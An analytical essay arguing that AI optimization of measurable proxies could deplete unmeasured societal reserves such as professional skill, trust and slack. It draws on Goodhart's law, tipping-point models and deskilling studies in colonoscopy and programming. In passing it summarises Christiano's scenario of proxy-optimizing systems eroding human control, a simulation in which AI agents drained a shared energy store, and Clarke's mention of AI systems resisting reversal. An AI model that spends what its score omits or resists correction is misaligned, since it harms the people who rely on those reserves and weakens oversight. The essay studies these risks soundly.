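# Societal Reserves That AI-Driven Optimization Could Deplete Without Measurement

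## What a societal reserve is and why optimization can run it down unseen

Societies rely on reserves that no balance sheet records, such as practised skill, trust between strangers, and the spare hours that let an office cope with an emergency. AI systems that pursue measurable goals could run these reserves down while every tracked number improves. Suppose a hospital's radiology department buys an AI tool that marks suspicious areas on scans. Its radiologists report more scans each week, patients wait less, and the error rate with the tool running falls a little. But because the radiologists now rarely read a scan without help, their unaided ability declines each year, and the hospital doesn't measure the decline. It matters when the tool goes down, or when a new scanner causes the tool to make errors that only a practised reader would catch. Researchers have looked for the same pattern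 in real colonoscopy clinics.

### Stocks and flows

The radiologists' unaided ability is a societal reserve, meaning a stock of capacity that draws little notice in normal times, absorbs shocks or errors, and takes time to rebuild. Scanners don't qualify because they are in visible use every day, and people complain as soon as there are too few. Obsolete film lying idle in a cupboard doesn't qualify because it would absorb no shock, and printer paper doesn't because the department can buy more the same afternoon.

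Ability became a reserve in this sense only when the tool arrived. Before then, people used it every working day, and every bad reading revealed where it was lacking. Now it serves as a backup for the tool.

A reserve is a stock, meaning a quantity at a moment. The services it provides, such as catching errors or reading scans during an outage, are a flow, meaning a quantity per week or per year. In an ordinary week that flow is close to zero whether the stock is large or small, so a manager who watches flows learns almost nothing about the stock. The systems analyst Donella Meadows included the size of buffers, relative to the flows around them, in her list of places to intervene in a system. According to a summary of her essay *Leverage Points*, she also cautioned that too large a buffer makes a system inflexible, so a bigger reserve is not always better.

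Depletion happens when people use up a reserve or let it degrade faster than they renew it. For example, people deplete a grain store by drawing on it and a skill by not using it.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers not calibrated to a real hospital, that the radiologists have 100 hours a week. They spend 10 on unaided practice that produces no counted reports and complete four reports in each remaining hour, or 360 a week. Their ability starts at 100 points. It loses a tenth of its level each year, and the ten weekly hours of practice restore ten points a year, so it holds steady. Now the manager halves the practice time. Output rises to 380 reports a week at once, while ability falls to 95 after a year and about 80 after five, and would eventually approach 50 if practice stayed at five hours. If the manager restores the full ten hours after those five years, another five years of practice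 bring ability back only to about 88. This decline is gradual, but reserves with a threshold, a level past which a small further change has a much larger effect, can fare much worse.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models the same separation formally. In its model, a person's adaptive capacity grows through exploration, meaning the person's own attempts at a problem. When AI assistance substitutes for exploration, more assistance lowers the growth rate of capacity, even as the person finishes tasks faster. When assistance prompts more exploration, more assistance raises that rate. The result is a theorem about a model and includes no data on real workers, but it clarifies that the dispute over harm is about whether the tool replaces practice or prompts more of it.

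### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The manager in the example pursued reports per week as a proxy for good diagnosis. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people actually want. Proxies are hard to avoid because most of what people value is hard to measure. Their failure is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The popular version of the law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

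*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can fail to serve the goal behind it. Selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise, so the top scorers are partly lucky. Pushing a measure to extreme values can create conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Acting on something that links the goal to the measure can raise the measure without advancing the goal. And people with aims of their own can exploit the measure, as in the possibly apocryphal story that residents of colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

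The causal variant matters most for reserves. Radiologists used to report quickly because they were skilled, so speed indicated skill. Now the tool makes them fast whether or not they are skilled, so speed no longer indicates skill. An audit that looks for gaming would find nothing, because nobody has cheated and every figure is accurate.

### Why an optimizer spends what its score leaves out

Goodhart's law describes how a measure stops tracking a goal, but it takes a further step to explain how reserves are drained. Keeping a reserve takes hours, money, floor space or duplicate suppliers, while its benefit arrives only in a shock and is not counted in the score. Cutting the reserve therefore frees resources at no recorded loss, and spending them on counted output raises the score. The same reasoning applies to each further cut until nothing remains to cut or somebody intervenes. *Expert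 Assessment* (2025), a review of the environmental risks of AI, describes the same tension in ecological and social systems, where resilience often depends on diversity and redundancy, and short-term efficiency usually conflicts with both.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned this reasoning into a theorem. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, but limited resources make it impossible to have more of everything. A machine optimizes a score that depends on only some of these attributes. The paper proves that if the optimization settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the score will be at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources to increase an attribute in the score. The score would then rise, so the optimization could not have settled.

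Their example is a recommender system with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers' score counts only revenue and engagement quality. In this illustration, which isn't based on a real platform, no attribute can fall below zero and each starts at 5, so total value is 20 and the score is 10. Optimizing the score raises revenue and engagement quality to about 7.1 each and reduces diversity and well-being to zero. The score rises from 10 to 14.1, while total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

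The theorem proves less about reserves than it first appears to, as the philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum does harm only if that minimum is bad enough. In Neth's example, people value two things equally and the machine pursues only one. If they start with three units of each, total value drops from 6 to about 4.25. If they start with two units of each, it rises from 4 to the same 4.25, because there was less to lose. The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly the damage would happen, so it could take a week or a century.

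Neth proposes that the harm does follow if some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every attainable world in which it sits at the minimum is worse than the present one. This condition seems likely to hold for a hospital's unaided skill. It may not hold for a particular layer of paperwork or a rarely used stockroom, and in that case running the reserve down is good management. The condition therefore has to be argued separately for each reserve.

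### What AI adds

Managers cut reserves long before AI, but AI may cut deeper for three reasons. First, it can search many more options. Manheim and Garrabrant note that Goodhart effects grow with the power used to optimize the proxy, and a system that can try thousands of staff rotas will find practice hours that no human planner would have thought to remove. Second, one system can operate across the planet, and Neth points out that a proxy failure then matters far more than when one person makes the mistake. Third, AI can make changes quickly. Meadows's list also includes the length of delays relative to the rate at which a system changes. If skill takes five years to rebuild and the targets adjust every week, hundreds of adjustments will happen before the first loss could show.

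Economists have started to model the result. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe an economy in which the cost of automating work falls, while the cost of verifying it stays high because verification takes human time. As the gap widens, measured activity rises and what they call hidden debt accumulates. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) similarly uses "capability debt" for lost human skill and "institutional debt" for weakened structures around it. Both works rely more on theory and analogy than on measured losses. However, Catalini and colleagues also note that AI turns unstructured activity into data, which expands what people can measure. Some reserves that no score includes today could therefore be included later.

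One simulation gives limited support for the idea that a more capable optimizer would look ahead and conserve the reserve on its own. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) had groups of AI agents, built on GPT, Gemini and Grok language models, draw on a shared energy store that refills over time. When demand was high relative to renewal, agents from all three families depleted the store. Setting the models to reason harder cut the average reserve gap from 0.455 to 0.102 for Gemini, but the changes for GPT (0.394 to 0.463) and Grok (0.576 to 0.581) were not statistically significant. Even the improved Gemini groups fell below the sustaining level on average. These results may not apply to a reserve such as a profession's skill, because the simulation modeled an energy store over only 24 rounds and the failure was partly one of coordination among agents.

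### Christiano's story and its critics

The best-known account of measurable goals crowding out human intentions is *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano contrasted goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading someone or reducing reported crime, with goals that are harder to measure, such as helping someone work out what is true or preventing crime. Trial and error works well for the easily measured goals, and machine learning makes it enormously more powerful. In his scenario, companies, police forces and legislatures hand more and more decisions to systems that optimize proxies. People do get richer for a time, but then the proxies stop tracking what they stood for. Police systems, for instance, produce a false sense of security and suppress complaints. People may never reach a single moment when they agree that things have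 gone wrong, and human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is heading.

He was writing about control over the future, and his scenario depends on AI running a large part of the economy. But a reserve can start to run down when a single department uses a single AI tool.

One objection is that people notice bad results and fix their metrics. In the 1940s, George Dantzig invented a standard method for solving optimization problems, which he later used to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds, he gave up on the method and ate sensibly. Most encounters with a new optimization method have gone roughly this way. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) surveys proxies in neuroscience,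 economics and ecology and concludes that the pressure on a proxy is general but the failure is often only partial. The University of Bonn's summary of that work (2023) lists competitive markets among the mechanisms that limit this failure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves showed that a person who keeps revising the score can, in theory, end up better off.

Christiano expects people to recognize problems, improve the proxies and impose ad hoc restrictions for a while, until the system grows too complex for human reasoning to repair. Neth argues that the revision strategy of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is difficult from the start because it requires someone to measure every attribute and how much each one matters, and people use a proxy because they lack those measurements. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping optimization once things get worse, which requires only knowing whether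 things are getting better or worse.

People can't tell even whether a reserve is growing or shrinking. Dantzig could see that his optimized diet included an absurd amount of vinegar before he ate any of it, but a hospital department whose staff have lost half their skill at working without AI sees shorter queues. Competition may not help either, since a hospital that pays for practice hours every week looks worse than its rivals until a shock comes.

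Societies can also need the capacity they are losing in order to correct the loss. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Sam Clarke (2020) listed dependency and deskilling (losing an ability because a tool now does the work) among the reasons societies might fail to reverse course, alongside short-term incentives, lobbying, resistance from the AI systems themselves, and honest disagreement while the metrics look good. He argued that if AI systems do most medical and legal work, societies would probably close many of the schools that train people to do it. His example of a failed proxy is CompStat, a crime-tracking system used by American police departments that affects officers' pay and promotion. By Clarke's account, reported crime in New York fell 80 per cent at one point, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40 per cent. The manipulation of the figures came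 to light because officers knew what was happening on the street and could describe it.

Clarke doubts that AI systems would be as easy to question. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on Clarke's post, thought this worry would be weaker if AI replaced individual people but left the structure of institutions in place. The reply to the objection is also stronger for some reserves than for others. It is strong for expertise and for the time people have to check work, because people use both to notice errors, but weak for spare hospital beds, because an administrator who has cut beds can still count them.

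### The questions and the candidates

How much a given reserve should worry us depends on the answers to four questions. What drains it, and does AI speed that up or merely accompany it? What renews it, and is that renewal a by-product of work that AI is taking over? Does it have a threshold, or does it decline in proportion to the pressure on it? How could the stock itself be measured? For skill, one candidate is a withdrawal test, which measures how people or organizations perform without the AI tool. It is less clear how to measure trust or diversity of thought.

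Seven stocks fit the definition well enough to examine:

- Practised human skill lets people catch a tool's errors and carry on without it.
- Shared general knowledge, which people build up partly by learning things for themselves, gives a society something to draw on when ready-made advice is wrong.
- Epistemic diversity, the range of independent views, methods and sources that a group draws on, keeps one mistake from becoming everybody's mistake.
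- Attention sets a society's review capacity, the amount of submitted material that accountable people can properly examine in a given time.
- Trust in institutions lets people accept a ruling or a public warning without checking it first.
- Informal norms, the unwritten rules that habit, reputation or expected disapproval keep up without formal penalty, restrain conduct that the written rules allow.
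- Slack, meaning staff, time, stock or equipment beyond what normal operation needs, gives an organization room to absorb a bad week.

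## How a slowly shrinking reserve can produce a sudden failure

Any of these seven stocks could shrink a little each year and still fail suddenly. People tend to call all such failures tipping points, a term that covers at least three processes. These differ in whether undoing the last change repairs the damage.

In the simplest process, demand exceeds a capacity limit. An office that can check 100 applications a day keeps up with 95, but at 105 its backlog grows by five every day. Once arrivals drop back to 95, the office works off the backlog.

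A buffer can also become smaller than the shocks it has to absorb. If a hospital cuts its spare beds from 20 to 10, nobody notices until 15 extra patients arrive in one night. Putting the 10 beds back fully restores the protection.

A decline that feeds itself is harder to undo. Suppose a bus company raises its fares and some passengers leave. The company runs fewer buses to save money, and the longer waits drive away more passengers, until the route closes. Cancelling the fare rise halfway through wouldn't bring back the people who left because of the waits. A tipping point is a threshold past which a decline feeds itself, so that undoing the last small change does not reverse it. The bus route has a tipping point, while the office and the hospital have only thresholds. The route can also settle in either of two states, a busy service or no service, which ecologists call alternative stable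 states.

### A model with a tipping point

A standard model of a fished population shows how a slowly shrinking reserve can suddenly fail. The numbers are illustrative and are not calibrated to a real fishery or society.

dR/dt = rR(1 − R/K) − h

Here R is the stock of fish and dR/dt is its rate of change per year. K, set at 100, is the level at which an unfished stock stops growing. The growth rate r, set at 0.1 a year, is how fast a very small unfished stock would grow. People take a fixed amount h each year.

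The term rR(1 − R/K) is the stock's natural growth per year. Growth is low when the stock is small, because few fish breed, and when it is near 100, because the fish compete for food. It peaks at 2.5 a year, when the stock is 50.

For any take h between 0 and 2.5, the stock holds steady at two levels, R = 50 ± 50√(1 − 0.4h), where growth equals the take. The upper level is stable because a stock slightly below it grows by more than people take and climbs back. The lower level is a breakpoint. A stock slightly below it grows by less than people take, so it shrinks, which reduces its growth further.

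| Yearly take (h) | Steady stock | Breakpoint | Share of the steady stock that one shock can remove without causing collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | Anything short of all of it |
| 1 | 89 | 11 | Nearly nine-tenths |
| 2 | 72 | 28 | About three-fifths |
| 2.4 | 60 | 40 | One-third |
| 2.5 | 50 | 50 | None |

Above 2.5 there is no steady stock, because the fish can never add that much in a year.

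The first whole unit of take lowers the steady stock by 11 points, while the last tenth of a unit before the limit lowers it by 10. The breakpoint also rises as the take increases. If a disease killed 21 points' worth of fish when the stock was steady at 60 out of 100, the stock would drop to 39 and then decline to zero, even with no increase in fishing. At a take of 1, the same loss would leave about 68, and the stock would recover. A manager might think a stock of 60 was safe if it had not changed for years.

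The outcome also depends on the stock's history, which is called path dependence. With the same take of 2.4, a stock of 45 climbs to 60 and a stock of 35 dwindles to nothing. The longer people wait to reverse the decline, the more they have to cut the take. A stock of 30 adds 2.1 a year, so it recovers only if they cut the take below 2.1. At 20 they must cut it below 1.6, and at 10 below 0.9. At zero even a complete ban does nothing, because no fish remain to breed.

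The fall can be slow at first. Suppose people raise the take from 2.4 to 2.6, just past the limit, when the stock is at 60. The stock loses only 0.2 points in the first year and is still above 58 after ten years, a change that a routine survey could easily miss. It takes about 157 years to fall from 60 to 40, another 46 to reach 20, and only 12 more to reach zero. The decline is slowest near 50, where growth almost balances the take. The timescale depends on the growth rate. If both the growth rate and the take were ten times larger, the whole collapse would take about 22 years instead of 216.

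A stock can therefore cross a threshold without any visible event. The slow start also leaves time to act, since returning the take to 2.4 would save the stock at any point before it fell to 40. But people would have to know that the limit was 2.5, and they couldn't learn that from the stock's level alone. Recovery from small losses becomes slower as the take approaches the limit, and researchers have tried to use this as an early warning.

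The breakpoint exists because people take the same amount however few fish are left. Suppose they took 4 per cent of the stock each year instead. The stock would again settle at 60, and the yearly take would still be 2.4. But if a shock cut the stock to 30, the take would drop to 1.2 while the fish added 2.1, so the stock would recover. The two fisheries would have identical records in normal years, although only the one with the fixed take could collapse after a shock.

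How quickly a social reserve shrinks depends partly on whether the demands on it ease as it does. If a hospital needs three senior nurses on every shift, and the number it employs falls from 60 to 35, each nurse has to cover more shifts, and the extra strain may cause more of them to leave. If the hospital closes wards as nurses leave, the strain on those who remain may not rise.

### Ecological origins

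The ecologist C. S. Holling gave an early form of the idea in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), which distinguished two properties that people often confuse. Stability is how quickly a system returns to its resting state after a disturbance. Resilience is how much disturbance it can absorb while the relationships within it persist. A system can have plenty of one and little of the other. For example, the spruce budworm, an insect of Canadian forests, swings between extreme rarity and huge outbreaks, and Holling argued that those swings help the insect and its forest to persist.

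Holling's best evidence came from the Great Lakes. In Lake Michigan, the yearly catch of lake trout fluctuated around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940. It rose for four years and then collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct there. The apparent trigger was the sea lamprey, a predator that spread through the lakes after the construction of the Welland Canal. There were very few lampreys at the time, but people were probably already catching as many trout as the stock could sustain, so a small number of extra deaths was enough to start the collapse. Holling concluded that fishing had made the stock vulnerable over a long period with no obvious signs of trouble, and that something else would have triggered the collapse if the lamprey hadn't.

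Other Great Lakes stocks fit the pattern of two resting states. Before 1930, people fished sturgeon, herring and whitefish heavily in several of the lakes until the populations crashed. When fishing eased, none showed any sign of returning to its former level. Slow recovery is expected for sturgeon, which mature late, but herring and whitefish should have recovered faster. The herring crashed in the early 1920s, before the worst decline in water quality, which counts against worsening water as the reason the populations stayed low. Holling admitted that his sample of cases was biased and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered fully.

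He also suggested that managing a fishery for its maximum sustained yield might make extinction more likely. In the model above, the maximum sustained yield is 2.5 a year, which is the catch at which no margin remains. An optimizer scored on the yearly catch but not on the margin would steer towards that point.

A second line of theory came from grazing land, where Noy-Meir (1975), in *Stability of Grazing Systems*, adapted predator-prey graphs to livestock and pasture. A herd of fixed size grazes each remaining plant more heavily as plants become scarcer, so at intermediate herd sizes the pasture can settle in either a well-covered or an overgrazed state. Walker and Meyers (2004) mention Robert May's 1977 paper on thresholds and breakpoints as another well-known early work. It reviewed how alternative stable states could arise in grazing systems, insect pests and human parasites.

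Ecologists later had better field evidence. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) reviewed lakes, reefs, woodlands, deserts and oceans. Shallow lakes were one of the best-studied cases. Underwater plants help keep the water clear, and clear water lets the plants grow. As fertilizer and sewage add nutrients, the water often stays clear until the nutrients pass a critical level, when it turns murky and most of the plants disappear. Fish then help keep it murky by stirring up sediment and eating the tiny animals that graze on algae.

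Cutting nutrients back to the level at which the plants vanished often doesn't bring the plants back. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its plants around 1970 as phosphorus rose, and regained them only in the 1990s, after phosphorus had fallen well below the level at which they collapsed. This gap between the points of collapse and recovery is called hysteresis. Having two stable states can also help with repair. In whole-lake experiments, temporarily removing most of the fish returned some lakes to a lasting clear state, provided nutrient levels weren't too high.

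Caribbean coral reefs show how a system can look healthy while it loses its protection. Heavy fishing removed many of the fish that eat algae, and sea urchins took over the grazing. A hurricane damaged the reefs in 1981, but the urchins kept the algae down and coral began to recolonize. Then a disease killed most of the urchins, and algae overgrew the reefs. Scheffer and colleagues point out that people tend to focus on the event that triggers a collapse rather than the earlier loss of resilience.

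### The evidence against common thresholds

These are selected cases of dramatic collapse, so they can't establish how common tipping points are. *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) used a broader sample of 36 sets of results from published meta-analyses, which pool many studies of the same question. The sets held 4,601 measured responses to pressures such as warming, fertilizer, fishing and land-use change. Since most of the original studies weren't designed to look for thresholds, the sample was less likely to favour them.

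The team first tested whether ecosystems responded differently under stronger pressure, and in 23 of the 36 sets they did. Next they looked for a change in the spread of responses, since some systems would have crossed a threshold and others would not. Eight sets showed a significant change, but only three looked as if a new kind of response had emerged above a threshold. Those three covered the effects of land-use change on mammals, warming on corals, and fertilizer on the respiration of microbes. Finally, the team tested whether responses fell into separate clusters, as one would expect from two stable states, and found no sign of this in any set. Damage usually increased gradually, with wide variation around the trend.

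This is strong evidence against assuming that a threshold exists, but much weaker evidence that thresholds are rare. When Hillebrand and colleagues ran their tests on simulated data with built-in thresholds, moderate noise made the cluster test useless, and the test for spread also weakened quickly. The experiments rarely lasted longer than a few tens of generations of the organisms involved. In the fishery model, a ten-year study that began just after the take rose to 2.6 would have recorded a fall of less than two points. Hillebrand and colleagues anticipated the objection that longer studies might find more thresholds. They argued that nobody has given a strong reason to expect this, and that a theory is untestable if its defenders can always ask for more time.

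Lade et al. (2021) objected that pooling data hides thresholds. If one lake turns murky at a low nutrient level and another at a high one, the combined data can look like a smooth slope even though each lake switched abruptly. They also argued that a warning can be useful even when nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. In behavioural experiments, people drawing on a shared resource avoided a threshold once they knew it existed.

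In their reply, Hillebrand et al. (2021) agreed that some ecosystems have thresholds, but noted that studies that look for one and find nothing are hard to publish. The published cases could therefore be a small share of the ecosystems that have thresholds, or all of them. Participants in those experiments were told that a threshold existed, but managers of real ecosystems rarely know whether one does. In another example of Goodhart's law, official safety limits also tend to turn into targets, as when governments set fishing quotas near the top of the range that scientists advise.

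I find the critics persuasive on single lakes and Hillebrand's team persuasive on what to expect before anyone has studied a particular case.

If nobody has studied a social reserve closely, it is reasonable to start by assuming that it will decline gradually, by an amount that varies widely from place to place. In the pooled data, responses varied more than fivefold even under the weakest pressures, so a system can still suffer serious damage without crossing any threshold.

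### What a claim about a social stock has to show

Walker and Meyers built their database because data on thresholds were scarce, even in ecology. Thresholds in social stocks are even harder to study, because nobody can experiment on a society's institutions the way ecologists experiment on whole lakes. Ecologists' standards of evidence still apply, though. Scheffer and colleagues warn that a large, sudden shift does not prove that a system has two stable states, because a system with only one can also respond steeply. Finding a feedback loop doesn't prove it either, because the loop may be too weak to create a second stable state.

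Anyone claiming that a social stock has a tipping point must therefore first identify a specific loop in which loss causes further loss. For the radiologists in the earlier example, the loop might be that as they get worse at reading scans, they rely more on the AI tool and so practise less. Economists have built a similar loop into a model of shared knowledge, in which people stop learning when AI advice is good enough.

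The claim also needs an estimate of the loop's strength. In that illustration, which is not calibrated to a real hospital, ability lost a tenth of its level each year, and each hour of weekly practice added one point a year. Without a loop, cutting weekly practice from ten hours to nine eventually lowers ability from 100 to 90. If the radiologists' weekly practice also falls by half an hour for every ten points of ability they lose, the same cut lowers ability to 80. The loop doubles the loss but doesn't create a tipping point, because the decline stops at 80 and restoring the hour eventually restores all of the lost ability.

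If they gave up more than an hour of practice for every ten points of ability lost, their ability would keep falling until they had no practice left to give up or began giving up less for each point lost. Losing ten points would reduce yearly decay by one point but yearly renewal by more than one.

Scheffer and colleagues give the same condition in a more general form. Their simplest model is dx/dt = a − bx + c f(x), where x is something unwanted, such as murkiness in a lake. The term a is the amount that arrives from outside, b is the rate at which the lake clears it, and c f(x) is the amount that existing murkiness generates through recycled nutrients. Two stable states are possible only if the slope of c f(x) exceeds b at some level of x. Deep lakes may respond smoothly to the same nutrients that cause a sudden shift in shallow ones, so a feedback loop measured in one hospital or profession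 may be much weaker in another.

Finally, there must be evidence that the two states exist. The experimental standard set by Beisner et al. (2003) is that the new state must persist after the experimenters stop manipulating the system. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) concluded that field observations can hint at alternative stable states, but a good diagnosis needs experiments and models.

A hospital group could apply this standard to unaided skill by intensively retraining half of its departments, chosen at random, and then returning them to the same tool, workload and practice rules as the rest. If skill in the retrained departments stayed high for years while the others stayed low, that would be good evidence of two stable states. If it fell back to the others' level, the departments would probably have only one stable state under those conditions, and lasting improvement would require more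 practice time. The follow-up would have to be long, since skill that fades slowly can look stable for a year or two.

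## Human expertise: skills lost through disuse and skills never formed

AI can reduce a profession's skill in two ways. Experienced doctors may get worse at examining patients once a tool does part of the work, and trainees who use the tool from their first day may never learn to work without it. Refresher practice might restore the experienced doctors' skill, but the trainees would have to learn it from the beginning. Their lack of skill also stays hidden for longer, because a profession can rely for decades on members who trained before the tool arrived.

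### Experienced doctors and an AI detector

The most direct evidence on skills lost through disuse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer. AI tools can now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

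Four Polish centres introduced such a tool in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used the days without the tool to check whether the doctors' own performance had changed. The 19 endoscopists studied had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided examinations. Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain this fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

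Something other than lost skill could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. Busier doctors may be more tired or hurried. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and some of the extra ones probably replaced screening colonoscopies. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen much less than the count did. But the suspension could also have changed the mix of patients, and the reason for referral was missing from the records in more than a third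 of cases.

Even with the tool switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, fewer than they had found without any help a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may have overstated the benefits of AI, because the unaided doctors in those trials had already become worse. But a change in patients or working conditions that lowered detection both with and without the tool would produce the same pattern. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never received the tool, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

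The fall was also uneven. Among the five women in the study, the detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. Among the fourteen men, it dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a drop small enough to be chance. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, since an ordinary three months usually follows an unusually good one. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, the ones most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063.

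Even if the tool did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. In an earlier experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when an AI detector was running. Doctors used to waiting for the detector to draw a box on the screen might search less carefully without it, but might quickly recover the old habit. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors get less practice at what the tool does and attend more to other parts of the work. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails, for example by scheduling regular practice with it switched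 off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in doctors' ability to detect adenomas without AI at a single Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had installed an AI detector in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and kept running totals of the doctors' results to see whether they were improving. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent improved both with and without AI. Those who started lower improved only with AI, but did not get worse without it.

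Slow decline is much easier to detect over three years than over three months, but the doctors also had time to improve through experience, which could hide a loss of skill. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring but noted that the study covered one centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the AI system on its team.

In the same data, Henry and East (2026) noticed that doctors had found significantly more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, they suggested that the tool distracts doctors by drawing their attention to tiny, harmless growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team reported 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. They argued that such small numbers probably reflected differences between the patients, especially since the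 cancers averaged about two centimetres across and a detector mainly helps with small growths. I don't think we can settle this from these data, but Henry and East's more general point holds either way. If a tool can raise the detection rate by marking tiny growths, the rate may no longer show which doctors inspect carefully, just as reporting speed stopped indicating skill in the radiology example.

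The Polish and Japanese doctors kept switching between working with AI and working without it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics, who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away altogether. The team measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, a simpler measure than the adenoma detection rate because it requires no laboratory analysis.

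| Share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the tool. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after the tool was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after its removal were between 0.76 and 1.12 times the original odds, with 95 per cent confidence. The Polish estimate was 0.69, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely among these Norwegian doctors, although the two studies used different measures. The result for the less experienced group is harder to interpret, because some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, and the more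 than a year of experience they had gained since the first phase could have offset a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues think the studies may be compatible. The Polish team measured unaided work while doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian team measured it after doctors had stopped using AI, so the effect may be real but temporary. If this explanation is right, the tool changes how doctors behave without reducing their skill. A hospital would still have a problem during an outage, because its doctors would be in the habit of relying on the tool.

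Longer exposure could do more damage, as an older case from accounting suggests. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm whose staff had long relied on conventional software, not a modern AI system, to track the value of fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, as they age. When the firm stopped using the program, the accountants discovered that they could no longer do the work properly by themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the skill eroding. The researchers describe a circle in which relying on the program made people complacent, so they paid less attention to what it was doing, understood less, and relied on it more. This is a single case, based largely on what people recalled, and it can't show how fast the skill declined or how common such losses are. But unlike the colonoscopy studies,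 it covers what happens when an organization has to manage without a tool it has used for years.

### Learning with an assistant

The accountants had once known how to do the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) examines what happens to people who learn with AI from the start. In the study, 52 software developers did two short tasks using Trio, a programming library new to them. The researchers randomly assigned some of the developers an AI assistant that could write all the code on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

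Those who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, against 67 per cent for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill programmers need to check what an AI system has written. The people who used the assistant had therefore learned less about how to supervise it.

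Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the participants and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
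| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. People chose their own way of working, and those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway, so the result doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning. The groups are also tiny. The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so the experiment measures what people took in during about half an hour and can't predict their competence a year later.

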